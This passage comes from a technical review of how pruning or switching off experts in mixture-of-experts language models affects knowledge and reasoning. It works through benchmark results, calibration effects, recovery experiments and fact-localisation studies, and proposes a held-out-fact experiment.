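In all four models, the corrected knowledge score fell further than mathematics and code. Part of the difference comes from WinoGrande, which tests ambiguous references more than facts, and from OpenBookQA, where the intact models scored only a few points above chance. On the two ARC tests alone, knowledge did worse than mathematics and code in two models, about the same in one, and better in Ling-lite-1.5. Running fewer experts therefore doesn't generally preserve knowledge better than mathematics and code. The clearest evidence that it does came from the most heavily damaged model, where most of the gap between knowledge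 and the other two was due to guessing.

### Deletions that harm reasoning more

Pruning doesn't reliably harm knowledge more, either. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues deleted a quarter of gpt-oss-20b's experts using several different rules:

| Rule for choosing experts | AIME 2025, solved of 30 | AIME retention | GPQA, correct of 197 | GPQA retention, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None deleted | 23 | – | 127 | – |
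| REAP | 22 | 96% | 94 | 58% |
| Total router probability, same number from each layer | 14 | 61% | 112 | 81% |
| Total router probability, number varies by layer | 17 | 74% | 87 | 49% |
| Random | 10 | 43% | 98 | 63% |
| MESA | 19 | 83% | 129 | 103% |

The paper describes these scores as averages over five runs in one place and as single runs in another. Each score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers, as a single run would, so differences of a few AIME problems may be due to chance. The large differences are less likely to be. REAP damaged GPQA scores far more than AIME scores, while deleting the experts with the least router probability from each layer damaged AIME scores more. Another rule that used router probability, but took more experts from some layers than others, damaged GPQA scores more. All the pruned models had lost the same number of experts, so the amount removed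 can't explain which test suffered more.

MESA, the paper's own method, is designed to prevent any domain from losing much more than the others. It starts with a provisional list of experts to delete and calculates what share of each domain's router probability goes to them. It then raises the scores of experts used by the worst-affected domain, makes a new list, and repeats this up to 20 times. The resulting model did as well as the original on GPQA, so three quarters of the experts were enough for this test. REAP lost 33 correct answers because it deleted the wrong quarter.

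Kapusuzoglu and colleagues think the conflict arises because training pushed gpt-oss-20b to spread router probability almost evenly over its experts. REAP's ranking would then depend mostly on the size of each expert's output, and they suggest this favours experts that calculate over experts that recall facts. They didn't test what the experts in either supposed group do.

REAP had a different effect on Gemma-4-26B-A4B, whose router distributes tokens less evenly among experts. Deleting a quarter of the experts lowered the AIME score from 75.56 to 35.56, or 47% of the original. The model kept 62% of its above-chance performance on GPQA and 88% on MMLU. These are single measurements, but a 40-point fall is too large to be explained by chance alone. Deleting whole experts can therefore harm performance on math problems that need long solutions more than on multiple-choice knowledge questions.

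Deleting experts at random makes the comparison simpler, because calibration text doesn't influence which experts are removed. The table combines results from Wang et al. and Kapusuzoglu et al., with scores corrected for chance where necessary.

| Model and share deleted at random | MMLU | GSM8K | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 25% | 37% | 24% | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 25% | 84% | 75% | 36% |
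| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 50% | 48% | 35% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, 25% | 84% | 88% | 43% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, 25% | 63% | 66% | – |

Pruning lowered MMLU and GSM8K scores by similar shares, never more than 14 percentage points apart, and lowered AIME scores by far more. Mixtral with half its experts deleted at random is an exception, since Lu and colleagues found that it kept 57% on MMLU and only 1% on GSM8K. Neither result fits the idea that pruning mainly destroys facts, because MMLU would then have fallen furthest.

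Deleting experts at random and running fewer experts have broadly similar effects. Both can reduce factual knowledge and school-level arithmetic by comparable amounts, and both severely harm competition mathematics. Where pruning harmed knowledge much more than reasoning, the result depended heavily on how researchers chose the experts to delete.

### Calibrating on the skill being tested

Calibration text explains many of those choices. Wang and colleagues calibrated on C4 for MMLU but on GSM8K's own training problems for GSM8K. The version of DeepSeek-V2-Lite that scored near chance on MMLU and the version that kept 57% of its GSM8K score are therefore different models, each missing a different half of the experts. Only the GSM8K version was calibrated on text that closely matched its test.

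The match can matter more than the difficulty of the problems. Wang and colleagues used GSM8K problems to prune Qwen3-30B-A3B before testing it on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and used the 2023 AIME to prune it before testing it on the 2024 AIME. The retention figures for half the experts deleted are:

| Rule for choosing experts | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration text | GSM8K | GSM8K | AIME 2023 |
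| How often the router selects them | 102% | 30% | 73% |
| EASY-EP | 45% | 21% | 82% |
| REAP | 98% | 53% | 68% |
| PEEP | 104% | 45% | 68% |
| Random | 35% | 15% | 0% |

AIME problems are generally harder than those in MATH500, and random deletion reduced the AIME score to zero. Yet every calibrated method in the table kept a larger share of its AIME score than of its MATH500 score. The AIME set is small, but the same order across four methods suggests that calibration text closely matched to the test can outweigh the extra difficulty. "Reasoning" also looks like too broad a category, since a model can keep its full GSM8K score and still lose 70% of its MATH500 score.

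The results for GLM-4.7-Flash have a similar weakness. Zhou and colleagues calibrated their own method on eleven domains, including knowledge questions, but tested REAP using an already published pruned model. Lasby and colleagues, who developed REAP, often calibrated on programming examples. If they did so for this model, that could explain why its programming scores stayed intact while its MMLU scores fell.

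Zhou and colleagues also changed the calibration text for their own method. With half of its expert neurons deleted and all eleven domains in the calibration text, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 0.61 on HumanEval and 4.00 on MBPP. When they used only the five domains that involve writing answers, those scores rose to 63.41 and 66.80, but retention on multiple-choice tests fell from about 91% to 80%. The number of deleted neurons was the same, so the change of text moved much of the damage from programming to knowledge.

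A pruned model may not have to sacrifice factual knowledge for reasoning, or the reverse, if enough experts remain. Yamaguchi and colleagues added general instructions to their biomedical calibration text for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. With half the experts deleted, this raised the result on general tests from 0.689 to 0.915 and barely changed biomedical multiple-choice accuracy, which went from 0.838 to 0.833. With three quarters deleted, the general result rose from 0.387 to 0.597, but biomedical accuracy fell from 0.665 to 0.563. The model apparently needed more than a quarter of its experts to do well in both domains.

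### Errors over a long answer

The length of the answer could still explain why competition mathematics suffers so much in models damaged at random or running fewer experts. If a model has an independent 1% chance of a fatal error at each step, its chance of completing a 200-step solution is

$$0.99^{200}\approx0.13$$

or 13%. That is close to the 13.5% of its mathematics and programming score that Qwen3-30B-A3B kept with two experts. The match is a coincidence of the chosen numbers, but it shows that small errors alone could produce such a drop, even if the model had lost no mathematical facts.

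A better check compares mathematics tests whose solutions differ in length. With three experts running, Qwen3-30B-A3B kept 94% of its GSM8K score but only 54% of its score on the 2024 AIME. The same error rate per token would produce both figures if AIME solutions were about ten times as long as GSM8K solutions, which is plausible. But AIME problems are also harder, and a damaged model may fail to find a method before solution length matters.

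Other results show that output length alone doesn't explain the loss. Chen and colleagues compared the ordinary version of Qwen3-30B-A3B with a version trained to reason at length before answering. The reasoning version wrote an average of 8,900 tokens per task and the ordinary version 3,700. With three experts running, the ordinary version kept 62% of its score on four hard tests. If both versions made independent fatal errors at the same rate per token, the reasoning version should have kept only about 32%, but it kept about 67%. Perhaps it corrects more of its mistakes, so fewer of them are fatal.

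Writing out an answer can also help a damaged model with knowledge questions. With three experts, Qwen3-30B-A3B kept 89% of its above-chance performance on MMLU-Pro, where it writes out an answer, but 55% on ARC-Challenge, where the software only compares the probabilities of the options. The tests differ in other ways too, but each token a model writes gives it another pass through the experts, and so another chance to run a useful one.

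The risk of a fatal error probably also varies a lot between tokens. Chen and colleagues tried rules that let some tokens use more experts than others. On LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss-20b scored 48.0 when every token used exactly two experts, and 62.5 under one of these rules, which used about two per token on average. A few difficult tokens may therefore cause much of the damage, and a calculation that assumes a constant error rate per token would leave this out.

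Length also does not explain REAP's effect on gpt-oss-20b, which lost 33 correct answers on GPQA but only one on AIME. AIME solutions are long, so accumulated errors should have lowered the AIME score too. The experts that REAP deleted must have mattered more for the GPQA questions, though not necessarily because they stored the relevant facts.

### Experts or neurons

If a model loses less knowledge from removing neurons scattered through many experts than from removing the same amount as whole experts, the expert may be the wrong unit for describing where knowledge is stored.

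Zhou and colleagues score each neuron by how much it contributes to the layer's output on text from a given domain. In the notation used earlier for an expert's neurons, the score is

$$I_{e,i}=\lVert v_{e,i}\rVert\sqrt{\sum_x\bigl(g_e(x)\,m_{e,i}(x)\bigr)^2}$$

As before, $v_{e,i}$ is the value the neuron writes, $m_{e,i}(x)$ is its coefficient and $g_e(x)$ is the expert's gate weight, which counts as zero if the expert doesn't run. A neuron scores highly if it often writes a lot in an expert that the router weights heavily. One version of the method adds up a neuron's scores across domains. The version that did best on GLM-4.7-Flash first divides each score by the layer's total for that domain, then takes the neuron's highest result, so a neuron that matters to only one domain can avoid being pruned.

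The most important neurons differ by domain. Zhou and colleagues compared the most important 6.25% of neurons in each layer of six models. Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. Some neurons within an expert also matter much more than others for a given domain. The overlap between samples from the same domain was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than it would be if each expert had contributed the same number of neurons but drawn them at random.

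This gives neuron pruning an advantage. Suppose two experts have four neurons each, and two neurons in each expert store something the model needs. Deleting either expert loses half the needed content, while deleting the four unneeded neurons removes just as many neurons and loses none of it. Neuron pruning can also delete every neuron in an expert, so with a perfect scoring rule it would never do worse than expert pruning. This extra freedom would lead us to expect the better MMLU score of the neuron-pruned GLM-4.7-Flash, whether or not experts hold copies of each other's knowledge.

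With a real scoring rule, choosing neurons can be much worse. When Zhou and colleagues halved Qwen3-30B-A3B, REAP averaged 60.77 over 11 tests and the better version of their neuron method averaged 52.66. An older neuron method, calibrated on GSM8K or MBPP, scored about 29. The scores of REAP and the newer neuron method fell in different places:

| Half of Qwen3-30B-A3B deleted | Question-answering tests, raw retention | Generative tests, raw retention |
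|---|---|---|
| Whole experts (REAP) | 67% | about 85% |
| Neurons, eleven calibration domains | about 91% | 36% |
| Neurons, five generative domains | 80% | 62% |

The figures marked "about" are derived from the paper's averages across all 13 tests. Deleting neurons preserved much more of the question-answering score but damaged written answers far more. Lu and colleagues saw a milder form of this in Mixtral, where removing half the weights within every expert gave a higher MMLU score but a lower GSM8K score than deleting half the experts.

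One possible reason is that scattered deletion changes nearly every expert a little. A single multiple-choice answer might survive that change, but a long solution would be exposed to it at every token. Deleting whole experts leaves the others intact, so if the calibration text resembles the test, most tokens may still go to experts that work exactly as before. If this explanation is right, scattered deletion preserves multiple-choice scores partly because those tests are less sensitive to small changes, and the scores are weaker evidence that the knowledge survived undamaged.

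Neuron pruning also leaves the router unchanged. Each token can still go to the experts the original router would choose, though damage in earlier layers may change some choices. When whole experts are removed, the router selects substitutes and the gate weights change. Some of the extra loss on MMLU and CMMLU after REAP could come from those substitutes rather than from losing facts stored in the deleted weights.

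The division into experts does partly match domains. A tenth of the experts held between 53% and 84% of the top 1% of neurons for a domain. Zhou and colleagues also looked at neurons that ranked in the top 6.25% for only one domain. For a given domain, about 13% to 23% of experts held an unusually large share of these neurons, and together those experts held 66% to 83% of them. The router also tended to send those experts more text from that domain. Experts seem to be mixtures, with some leaning strongly towards one domain and others serving several.

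Even neurons don't correspond neatly to knowledge. Within a single subject or language, multiple-choice and written versions shared only 35% of their top neurons on average, compared with 61% to 67% for two samples in the same format. Some of a model's "medical" neurons may therefore help it choose between options or write an explanation, regardless of the medical facts involved. To compare experts and neurons as places where facts are stored, researchers would need to delete the same number of neurons in each case, either scattered or as whole experts, using the same calibration text and routing. They would then need to test the same facts in both formats.

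## Knowledge that is lost and knowledge that is out of reach

When a pruned model gets a question wrong, the knowledge it needs may be lost, meaning that no surviving weights encode it, or out of reach, meaning that surviving weights encode it but the model doesn't use them to produce the answer. Suppose only one expert links Paris to France, and the router selects it because of how an expert in an earlier layer processes the question. Deleting the expert with the link loses the fact, while deleting the earlier one may only put it out of reach. Either deletion could lead to the same wrong answer.

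Knowledge can also be partly lost. In the earlier example of a layer that spreads every fact over four experts, deleting two of those experts leaves half of each fact in the weights. The model can't answer questions about a fact stored this way, but it would need much less training to relearn it than to learn a new one.

### What a recovery can prove

One way to distinguish lost knowledge from knowledge that is out of reach is to repair the pruned model and test it again, though what the result proves depends on what the repair adds.

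| Repair | What it adds | What a recovery shows |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | No weights | The model still had the ability, unless the examples give away the answer |
| Another attempt | No weights | The model still had the ability, unless someone picks the right answer out of several |
| Retraining the router | A few weights, which only select and weight experts | The surviving parts can produce the answer |
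| Tuning the experts | Changes to many weights, which could store new facts | The fact survived, if the tuning data didn't contain or imply it |
| Restoring deleted experts | Some of the deleted weights | Nothing about what the survivors held |

Tuning is the hardest of these to interpret. For example, Mixtral's near-complete recovery on GSM8K after training on MetaMathQA could have come from relearning arithmetic.

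A failed repair proves less than a successful one, because a better prompt or different training might still have recovered the fact.

### Prompt examples and tuning in Mixtral

In *Finding Fantastic Experts in MoEs*, Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 16 measures of an expert's importance in Mixtral. The measures use the expert's weights, the router's selections, the expert's outputs, or the gradients, which indicate how sensitive the loss is to each weight. For each measure, they tried deleting the highest-scoring experts and, separately, the lowest-scoring ones. Deleting the experts with the smallest outputs on C4 worked best overall.

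They also compared three ways of deleting experts. The first deleted all the chosen experts at once. The second deleted one expert per layer at a time and recalculated the experts' scores after each round. The third did the same but also tuned the model briefly on C4 between rounds. The table shows the base model's MMLU scores after the experts with the smallest outputs were deleted. The intact model scored 60.01.

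| Experts deleted per layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 52.97 | 43.97 | 13.55 | 18.91 | 12.63 | 5.82 |
| One at a time | 48.51 | 47.81 | 45.63 | 35.74 | 29.71 | 23.88 |
| One at a time, with tuning | 49.54 | 49.65 | 47.13 | 40.79 | 37.24 | 28.12 |

Lost knowledge alone can't explain a score of 5.82, since guessing would score about 25. This model must usually have failed to give a valid answer. If all its valid answers were guesses, it gave one on only about 23% of the questions.

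The gradual procedure scored much higher, but the two procedures kept different experts, so its scores don't show that the other models still had the knowledge. Small differences in the table also mean little, because the scores for "all at once" and "one at a time" differ by 4.5 points even when only one expert is deleted per layer, where the two procedures should be identical.

Jaiswal and colleagues conjecture that deleting experts mainly harms a model's ability to follow instructions, and that its knowledge and reasoning largely survive. These are the base model's scores without any examples in the prompt, before and after they deleted half the experts gradually, with tuning on C4:

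| Test | Intact | Half deleted |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 78.18 | 60.02 |
| ARC-Easy | 91.94 | 71.41 |
| HellaSwag | 64.88 | 50.78 |
| MMLU | 60.01 | 51.33 |
| WinoGrande | 56.59 | 49.56 |

(The MMLU score of 51.33 conflicts with the 40.79 that the paper gives elsewhere for what seems to be the same model.)

To test the conjecture, they gave the intact and pruned models worked examples in the prompt and, in a separate experiment, fine-tuned both. They plot the results as curves without listing the scores, but they report that both methods greatly narrowed the gap between the pruned and intact models. After fine-tuning, models missing half or more of their experts still performed well without any examples, and some pruned models beat the intact one on BoolQ and ARC-Easy.

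The prompt examples are the better evidence that knowledge survives, because they add no weights. But part of the gain could come from the model guessing where it previously gave invalid answers, and we would need the individual scores to separate this effect from surviving knowledge.

The fine-tuning used each test's own training questions, including 63,238 for WinoGrande and 9,427 for BoolQ, so it could have taught the models a good deal about the tasks. MMLU is more informative because it had only 1,531 training questions, too few to cover most of the facts in its 14,042 test questions over 57 subjects. A recovery on MMLU would therefore mostly reflect knowledge that had been out of reach, or better guessing from the wording of the options.

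Lu and colleagues' results suggest that trouble following instructions doesn't explain the whole loss. Mixtral with half its experts removed kept only 52% of its above-chance score on MMLU, even though the software compared the probabilities of the options and didn't need the model to write a valid answer.

Brief tuning also soon stopped helping. Deleting six of the eight experts in each layer with the gradual procedure raised Mixtral's perplexity on C4 from 7.44 to 17.39. Tuning on about 1.1 million tokens reduced it to 13.05, but twice as many tokens reduced it only to 13.01. If tuning restored access to surviving knowledge and the rest was lost, one would expect a quick gain followed by a plateau. However, the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights, was very low, so the tuning may have been too gentle to do more.

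### A reasoning model that repeats itself

In *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, Jha (2026) used REAP to cut Ornith-1.5-122B, an open reasoning model, from 256 routed experts per layer to 64, and stored most of its weights at roughly two bits each. The pruned model solved 71 of 120 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. On 44 others, it repeated the same passage until it reached the token limit, without ever giving an answer. The unpruned model at the same precision solved 107 and never got stuck in a loop, so the loops were caused by the pruning rather than the low precision.

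We can infer little about what the model knows from a loop. Jha first tried a penalty that makes recently used tokens less likely. With this penalty, the pruned model solved 86 of the 120 problems, and the number of loops that reached the token limit fell from 44 to 25. On another 124 problems, the penalty raised the number solved only from 74 to 80, a difference that could be due to chance.

Jha then let the model try again if software detected a loop and stopped the answer, or if the answer hit the token limit, with up to three attempts in total. Each attempt used the same prompt but different random choices. On 130 new problems, with the penalty in place, the model solved 89 on its first attempt and 104 within three. Retries didn't depend on whether a program was correct, so the gain didn't come from generating programs until one passed. The pruned model could therefore still solve at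 least 15 of the 41 problems it had failed at first.

It is harder to say how much of the damage from pruning the penalty and retries repaired, because an intact model may also solve more problems with several attempts, and Jha didn't run the intact model on the new problems. On the original 120 problems, the pruned model solved 88 with the penalty and retries, still well below the 107 the intact model solved without either.

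Jha next changed the weights, adding a small trained correction to every kept expert and restoring the two deleted experts that REAP ranked highest in each layer. Jha trained the corrections to make each layer's output match the full layer's, much as Markovic-Voronov and colleagues had done. Both models in the final comparison had the penalty and up to three attempts.

| 130 new problems | Without corrections or restored experts | With both |
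|---|---|---|
| Solved on the first attempt | 89 | 100 |
| Solved after up to three attempts | 104 | 116 |
| Finished with a wrong answer | 16 | 8 |
| Still looping | 9 | 4 |

The difference of 12 problems is 9.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.1 to 15.4. Jha fixed the method and the rules for judging it before running the model on these problems, which makes the result more trustworthy than a gain on problems used to develop the method. For example, an earlier edit to the attention heads raised the number solved from 71 to 81 on the 120 development problems, but lowered it from 74 to 68 on 124 others.

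The 12 extra problems are still poor evidence that the surviving experts already had the missing ability. The two restored experts bring back deleted weights, and the corrections add about 300 million new parameters, roughly 1% as many as the kept experts have. Jha trained the corrections to imitate the full set of experts, on text that included the pruned model's attempts at other LiveCodeBench problems. It is also unclear which change helped. On the 120 development problems, with the penalty and a single attempt, the model solved 84 with no change to its weights, 88 with corrections alone, and 93 with corrections and restored experts. The last two scores are too close to distinguish.

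The repair removed only about 23% of the error in a typical layer's output. Most of what the deleted experts computed was still missing, but the model solved 116 of the 130 problems, so much of that computation was evidently unnecessary for them. The benefit didn't extend to two older sets of shorter programming problems. The model solved 145 of 164 problems in one set, up from 144 before the repair, and 269 of 378 in the other, down from 276.

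### Retraining only the router

The router has far less room to store anything new, since it accounts for only about 0.04% of the parameters in Qwen3-30B-A3B. In *Is Retraining-Free Enough?*, Hyeon and Do (2026) froze all of a pruned model except the router, which they trained on 3,000 passages from C4 so that the model's next-token probabilities came closer to those of the intact model.

The largest recovery was in a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B from which a pruning method called CFES had removed a quarter of the experts. MedQA and MedMCQA are tests of medical knowledge.

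| Test | Intact | Pruned | Pruned, router retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 93.9 | 13.4 | 70.1 |
| MBPP | 67.8 | 11.4 | 47.2 |
| GSM8K | 86.3 | 41.2 | 64.8 |
| MMLU | 71.1 | 54.7 | 62.9 |
| MedQA | 45.6 | 29.7 | 37.7 |
| MedMCQA | 54.2 | 36.2 | 39.2 |

The model can't have learned to program from 3,000 web passages by changing only its router, so most of the programming ability it seemed to have lost must have been out of reach. The same is probably true of about half the loss on MMLU and MedQA, but on MedMCQA the model regained only 3 of the 18 points it had lost.

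The scores before retraining were also a poor guide to how much knowledge pruning had removed. The model scored 62.1 on GSM8K after CFES deleted three eighths of its experts, 21 points higher than after CFES deleted only a quarter.

Retraining the router hardly improved other pruned models. Qwen3's MMLU score fell from 71.1 to 64.8 after REAP deleted three eighths of its experts, and retraining the router raised it only to 65.1. Its MedMCQA score fell from 54.2 to 41.0 and recovered only to 41.1. The pruned model did as well as the intact one on GSM8K, so a general breakdown is unlikely to explain its losses on the knowledge tests. Lost knowledge is a more plausible explanation, although general web text may also have been the wrong data for training the router to handle medical questions.

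Mixtral with three of its eight experts deleted by REAP didn't recover either. Its MMLU score went from 28.3 to 28.7, and its GSM8K score from 3.1 to 3.3. Hyeon and Do suggest that a router with few experts has too few alternatives. With five experts left, Mixtral's router can select only 10 pairs, whereas a Qwen3 router with 80 experts left can select about 29 billion sets of eight. But the pruned Mixtral's starting scores were suspiciously low. Lasby and colleagues deleted even more of Mixtral's experts with the same method, and their model still averaged 67.3 on eight multiple-choice tests. A fault in the set-up could explain the difference, so this result is weak evidence about the knowledge left in Mixtral's surviving experts.

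### What the router can and can't repair

In a later study, Hyeon and Do (2026), in *Beyond Retraining-Free MoE Compression*, divide the change in a pruned layer's output into two parts:

$$y-y'=\sum_{i\in S}(g_i-g_i')E_i+\Bigl(\sum_{i\in D}g_iE_i-\sum_{i\in R}g_i'E_i\Bigr)$$

*y* and *y′* are the outputs before and after pruning, and $g_i$ and $g_i'$ are the gate weights. *S* contains the experts that run both before and after, *D* those that no longer run, and *R* their replacements. The first sum is the effect of changing the weights of the experts in *S*, and the part in brackets is the effect of replacing the experts in *D* with those in *R*.

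In the four-expert layer from earlier, when B takes C's place, the first part is about (−0.60, 0) and the second is (−0.12, 0.42). For this token, the router could at best reduce the change from 0.83 to 0.17, by lowering A's weight from 0.88 to 0.62 and giving B the rest.

The repair is nearly complete, even though B isn't a copy of C. So if an ability returns after the router is retrained, it doesn't follow that any surviving expert has a copy of what was deleted.

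A real router also needs weights that work for every token, and after compression it rarely selects the same experts as before. Hyeon and Do compared the experts selected before and after pruning or merging in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The selection was unchanged in only 8% of cases with half the experts left and in 32% with three quarters left, counting each token in each layer as one case.

They then measured how much different kinds of retraining helped. They pruned or merged the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B with two methods each, keeping 50%, 62.5% or 75% of the experts. The average over 28 tests fell from 48.37 to 39.01. Each row of the table uses the same 3,000 passages from C4 and ordinary next-token prediction.

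| Weights retrained | Gain in points | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Router | 0.23 | 2% |
| Router and all experts | 2.31 | 25% |
| All weights | 3.49 | 37% |

The CFES model's recovery was therefore exceptional. In most cases, poor routing that brief retraining can fix seems to cause only a small part of the damage.

Retraining the weights outside the experts added 1.18 points, although pruning hadn't changed those weights. Hyeon and Do think these weights learn to compensate for the disturbed hidden states they receive. The largest gains were on multiple-choice tests and on tests where the model writes out its reasoning. Scores in mathematics and programming barely improved, and in the pruned models they fell slightly.

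A few thousand web passages can't contain most of the facts in these tests, so the model probably didn't relearn many of them. Adding more text also helped less than one would expect if the model were relearning facts. Retraining all the weights on only 1,024 passages gained 2.78 points, or 80% of the gain from 3,000. Hyeon and Do also found that retraining stopped some models from repeating themselves or ending their output too early. Much of the recovery could therefore come from the model writing properly again.

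### A test with held-out facts

None of these studies seems to test whether tuning recovers specific facts withheld from the tuning data. Such a test could distinguish lost facts from facts out of reach much better than a benchmark average.

Researchers could invent about 2,000 people and assign each an arbitrary birthplace. They would train an unpruned model on a mix of these facts and ordinary text until it could state the facts in several wordings. After pruning the model, they would collect the facts it no longer gave under any of several prompts or after repeated attempts. They would then tune the pruned model on a random half of those facts and test it on the other half. A second model, identical except that it had never learned the invented facts, would go through the same pruning and tuning. Its score on the held-out half would show how many correct answers to expect from guessing.

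If the model that had learned the facts recovered held-out birthplaces and the other model didn't, the pruned weights must still have encoded them. If only the birthplaces in the tuning data came back, the held-out ones might be lost, but the tuning may also have failed to restore access to them. Two further models would help to rule out that second explanation. In one, researchers would keep all the experts but scramble the router, so the facts would be out of reach but not lost, and tuning should bring many of them back. In the other, they would store the facts mainly in added experts, much as *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* did with hazardous biology, and delete those experts before tuning, so few of the facts should return.

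Researchers could repeat the test while training only the router, then only the experts, to find out which restores the facts. They could also count the training steps each model needs to learn a missing birthplace. If the pruned model relearned it faster than the model that had never learned it, some trace of the fact probably survived pruning. Invented facts may be stored differently from facts learned over a full training run, so the test should also include obscure real ones, with every mention of them removed from the tuning data.

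## Locating single facts by switching off experts

A benchmark average can't show where a model stores a fact, because it doesn't record which facts the model lost. Suppose deleting expert A alone or expert B alone makes a model fail 10 questions out of 100, so it scores 90 either way. If the two sets of failed questions don't overlap, each expert may hold facts that the other lacks. If the model fails the same 10 questions both times, it needs both experts for those facts, perhaps because one detects the subject and the other supplies the answer.

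To test a single fact, or one kind of fact, researchers pick the experts that seem to matter for it, switch off only those, and ask the model about it again. This disturbs the model far less than pruning does, and researchers can use unrelated facts as a control.

### Ranking experts by their effect on the answer

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, started from single neurons. They gave models prompts such as "The capital of Canada is the city of" and scored each neuron by how much its output raised the log probability of the right answer:

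$$A_{e,i}=\log p(\text{answer}\mid u+g_e\,m_{e,i}\,v_{e,i})-\log p(\text{answer}\mid u)$$

Here *u* is the hidden state that enters the experts, and $g_e\,m_{e,i}\,v_{e,i}$ is what neuron *i* of expert *e* adds to it. The probabilities are those the model would give if it predicted directly from that hidden state. A neuron that raises the answer's probability from 1% to 2% scores log 2, or about 0.69.

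This score measures only how much a neuron pushes the prediction towards the answer itself. A neuron in an early layer that marks Canada as a country would score close to zero, even if later layers needed its output to predict the capital. That probably explains why the leading experts are all in the last eight of 24 layers in Qwen1.5-MoE and the last six of 16 in OLMoE.

For each of 12 relations, such as countries and their capitals, Li and colleagues took the 100 highest-scoring neurons and ranked the experts by how many of these neurons they contained. They then blocked the top one, five or ten experts. Their measure was mean reciprocal rank (MRR):

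$$\text{MRR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_q}$$

where *N* is the number of prompts and $\text{rank}_q$ is the place of the right answer in the model's list of predictions for prompt *q*. A right answer in first place counts 1, in second place 0.5 and in tenth place 0.1. An MRR of 0.75 could mean that the model has lost a quarter of the capitals entirely, or that it puts half of them second and the rest first.

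| Relation | Qwen1.5-MoE, ten blocked | OLMoE, ten blocked | Mixtral, ten blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 0.71 → 0.40 | 1.00 → 0.76 | 1.00 → 0.93 |
| Language of a country | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.96 → 0.68 | 0.98 → 0.97 |
| Birthplace suggested by a name | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.82 → 0.60 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
| Colour of the inside of a fruit | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.41 | 0.74 → 0.56 |
| Category of an object | 0.83 → 0.79 | 0.80 → 0.66 | 0.76 → 0.72 |
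| First letter of a word | 0.96 → 0.92 | 0.79 → 0.48 | 1.00 → 0.99 |
| Age associated with an occupation | 0.22 → 0.36 | 0.36 → 0.40 | 0.35 → 0.58 |
| Average of all 12 relations | 0.66 → 0.61 | 0.68 → 0.51 | 0.82 → 0.78 |

The paper's abstract reports losses on geographic facts of 43% for Qwen1.5-MoE and 76% for OLMoE. The Qwen1.5-MoE figure matches the result for capitals, apart from rounding, but the OLMoE figure doesn't match anything in the tables. OLMoE's MRR for capitals fell from 1.00 to 0.76, a loss of 24%, so the abstract seems to report the remaining score as the loss. OLMoE therefore lost less on capitals than Qwen1.5-MoE did.

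In Qwen1.5-MoE, blocking the top five experts for capitals lowered the MRR only from 0.71 to 0.68, but blocking five more lowered it to 0.40. The second five may include an expert that matters much more than its rank suggests, or some of them may have compensated when only the first five were blocked. Blocking the second five alone would distinguish these explanations, but Li and colleagues don't report that test.

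The paper also doesn't report results for blocking ten random experts, or the experts for a different relation. The second control would matter most, because the lists of top experts for different relations overlap. Expert 59 in layer 20 of Qwen1.5-MoE, for example, is among the top five for capitals, languages and birthplaces. An expert like that could contribute to any question about places, and the experiment doesn't show that it stores anything specific to Ottawa.

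### Depth, shared experts and other differences

Across all 12 relations, blocking ten experts lowered MRR by 25% in OLMoE but by only about 7% in Qwen1.5-MoE. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to Qwen1.5-MoE's greater depth and to its shared expert, which they think makes up for the blocked ones.

Mixtral counts against the second half of that explanation, because it has no shared expert yet lost only 5%. Its 32 layers are still consistent with the role of depth, but the three models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of depth.

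The shared expert could also keep Qwen1.5-MoE's score up without duplicating what the routed experts know. About 75 of the model's 100 most important neurons are in shared experts, which the researchers left running, so blocking routed experts could disable at most about 25 of the 100. OLMoE has no shared expert, so blocking could disable any of its 100 most important neurons. Blocking the same number of experts therefore probably removed much more of what OLMoE was using.

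Another of their experiments suggests that the shared and routed experts do different jobs. The right answer was among Qwen1.5-MoE's top ten predictions for 85% of prompts. This fell to 3% with only the shared expert running in each layer, to zero with only the highest-ranked routed expert, and to 82% with both. If either were a backup for the other, it should be able to do at least part of the work alone. But running so little of every layer must also badly disturb the hidden states, so the near-zero scores understate what each could do.

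Mixtral's resistance is striking because ten of its experts contain about 143,000 neurons, roughly ten times as many as ten experts in either of the other models. Li and colleagues suggest that Mixtral's experts may have started as copies of the feed-forward layers in Mistral 7B, an earlier dense model, which would make the replacements unusually good. Another possible explanation is that Mixtral, the largest of the three models, scores well-known answers so far above the alternatives that moderate damage doesn't change their rank.

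In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared OLMoE with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same laboratory, on 906 examples from the same 12 relations. They masked the 1% of feed-forward neurons that scored highest on a similar measure. The share of prompts with the right answer in the top ten fell by about 35% in OLMoE and about 96% in OLMo. They conclude that a mixture-of-experts model spreads its knowledge more widely than a dense one.

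The gap may have other causes. OLMoE trained on twice as much text, with more code and mathematics. It also runs only an eighth of its experts for any token, so some of the masked neurons would not have run for a given prompt. The attention heads are the best clue that something besides the experts is involved. Masking the ten most important heads reduced OLMoE's performance by less than 10% and OLMo's by about 50%, although ten heads are 4% of OLMoE's total and only 1% of OLMo's. Attention heads lie outside the experts, so dividing the feed-forward layers into experts can't by itself explain why masking heads hurts OLMoE less.

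### Using languages to find the experts for one fact

Bandarkar and colleagues narrowed the search from kinds of fact to single facts. Their method relies on a common failing of language models, which can often answer a question in some languages but not in others. If certain experts run mainly in the languages where the model answers correctly, the model may need them for that fact.

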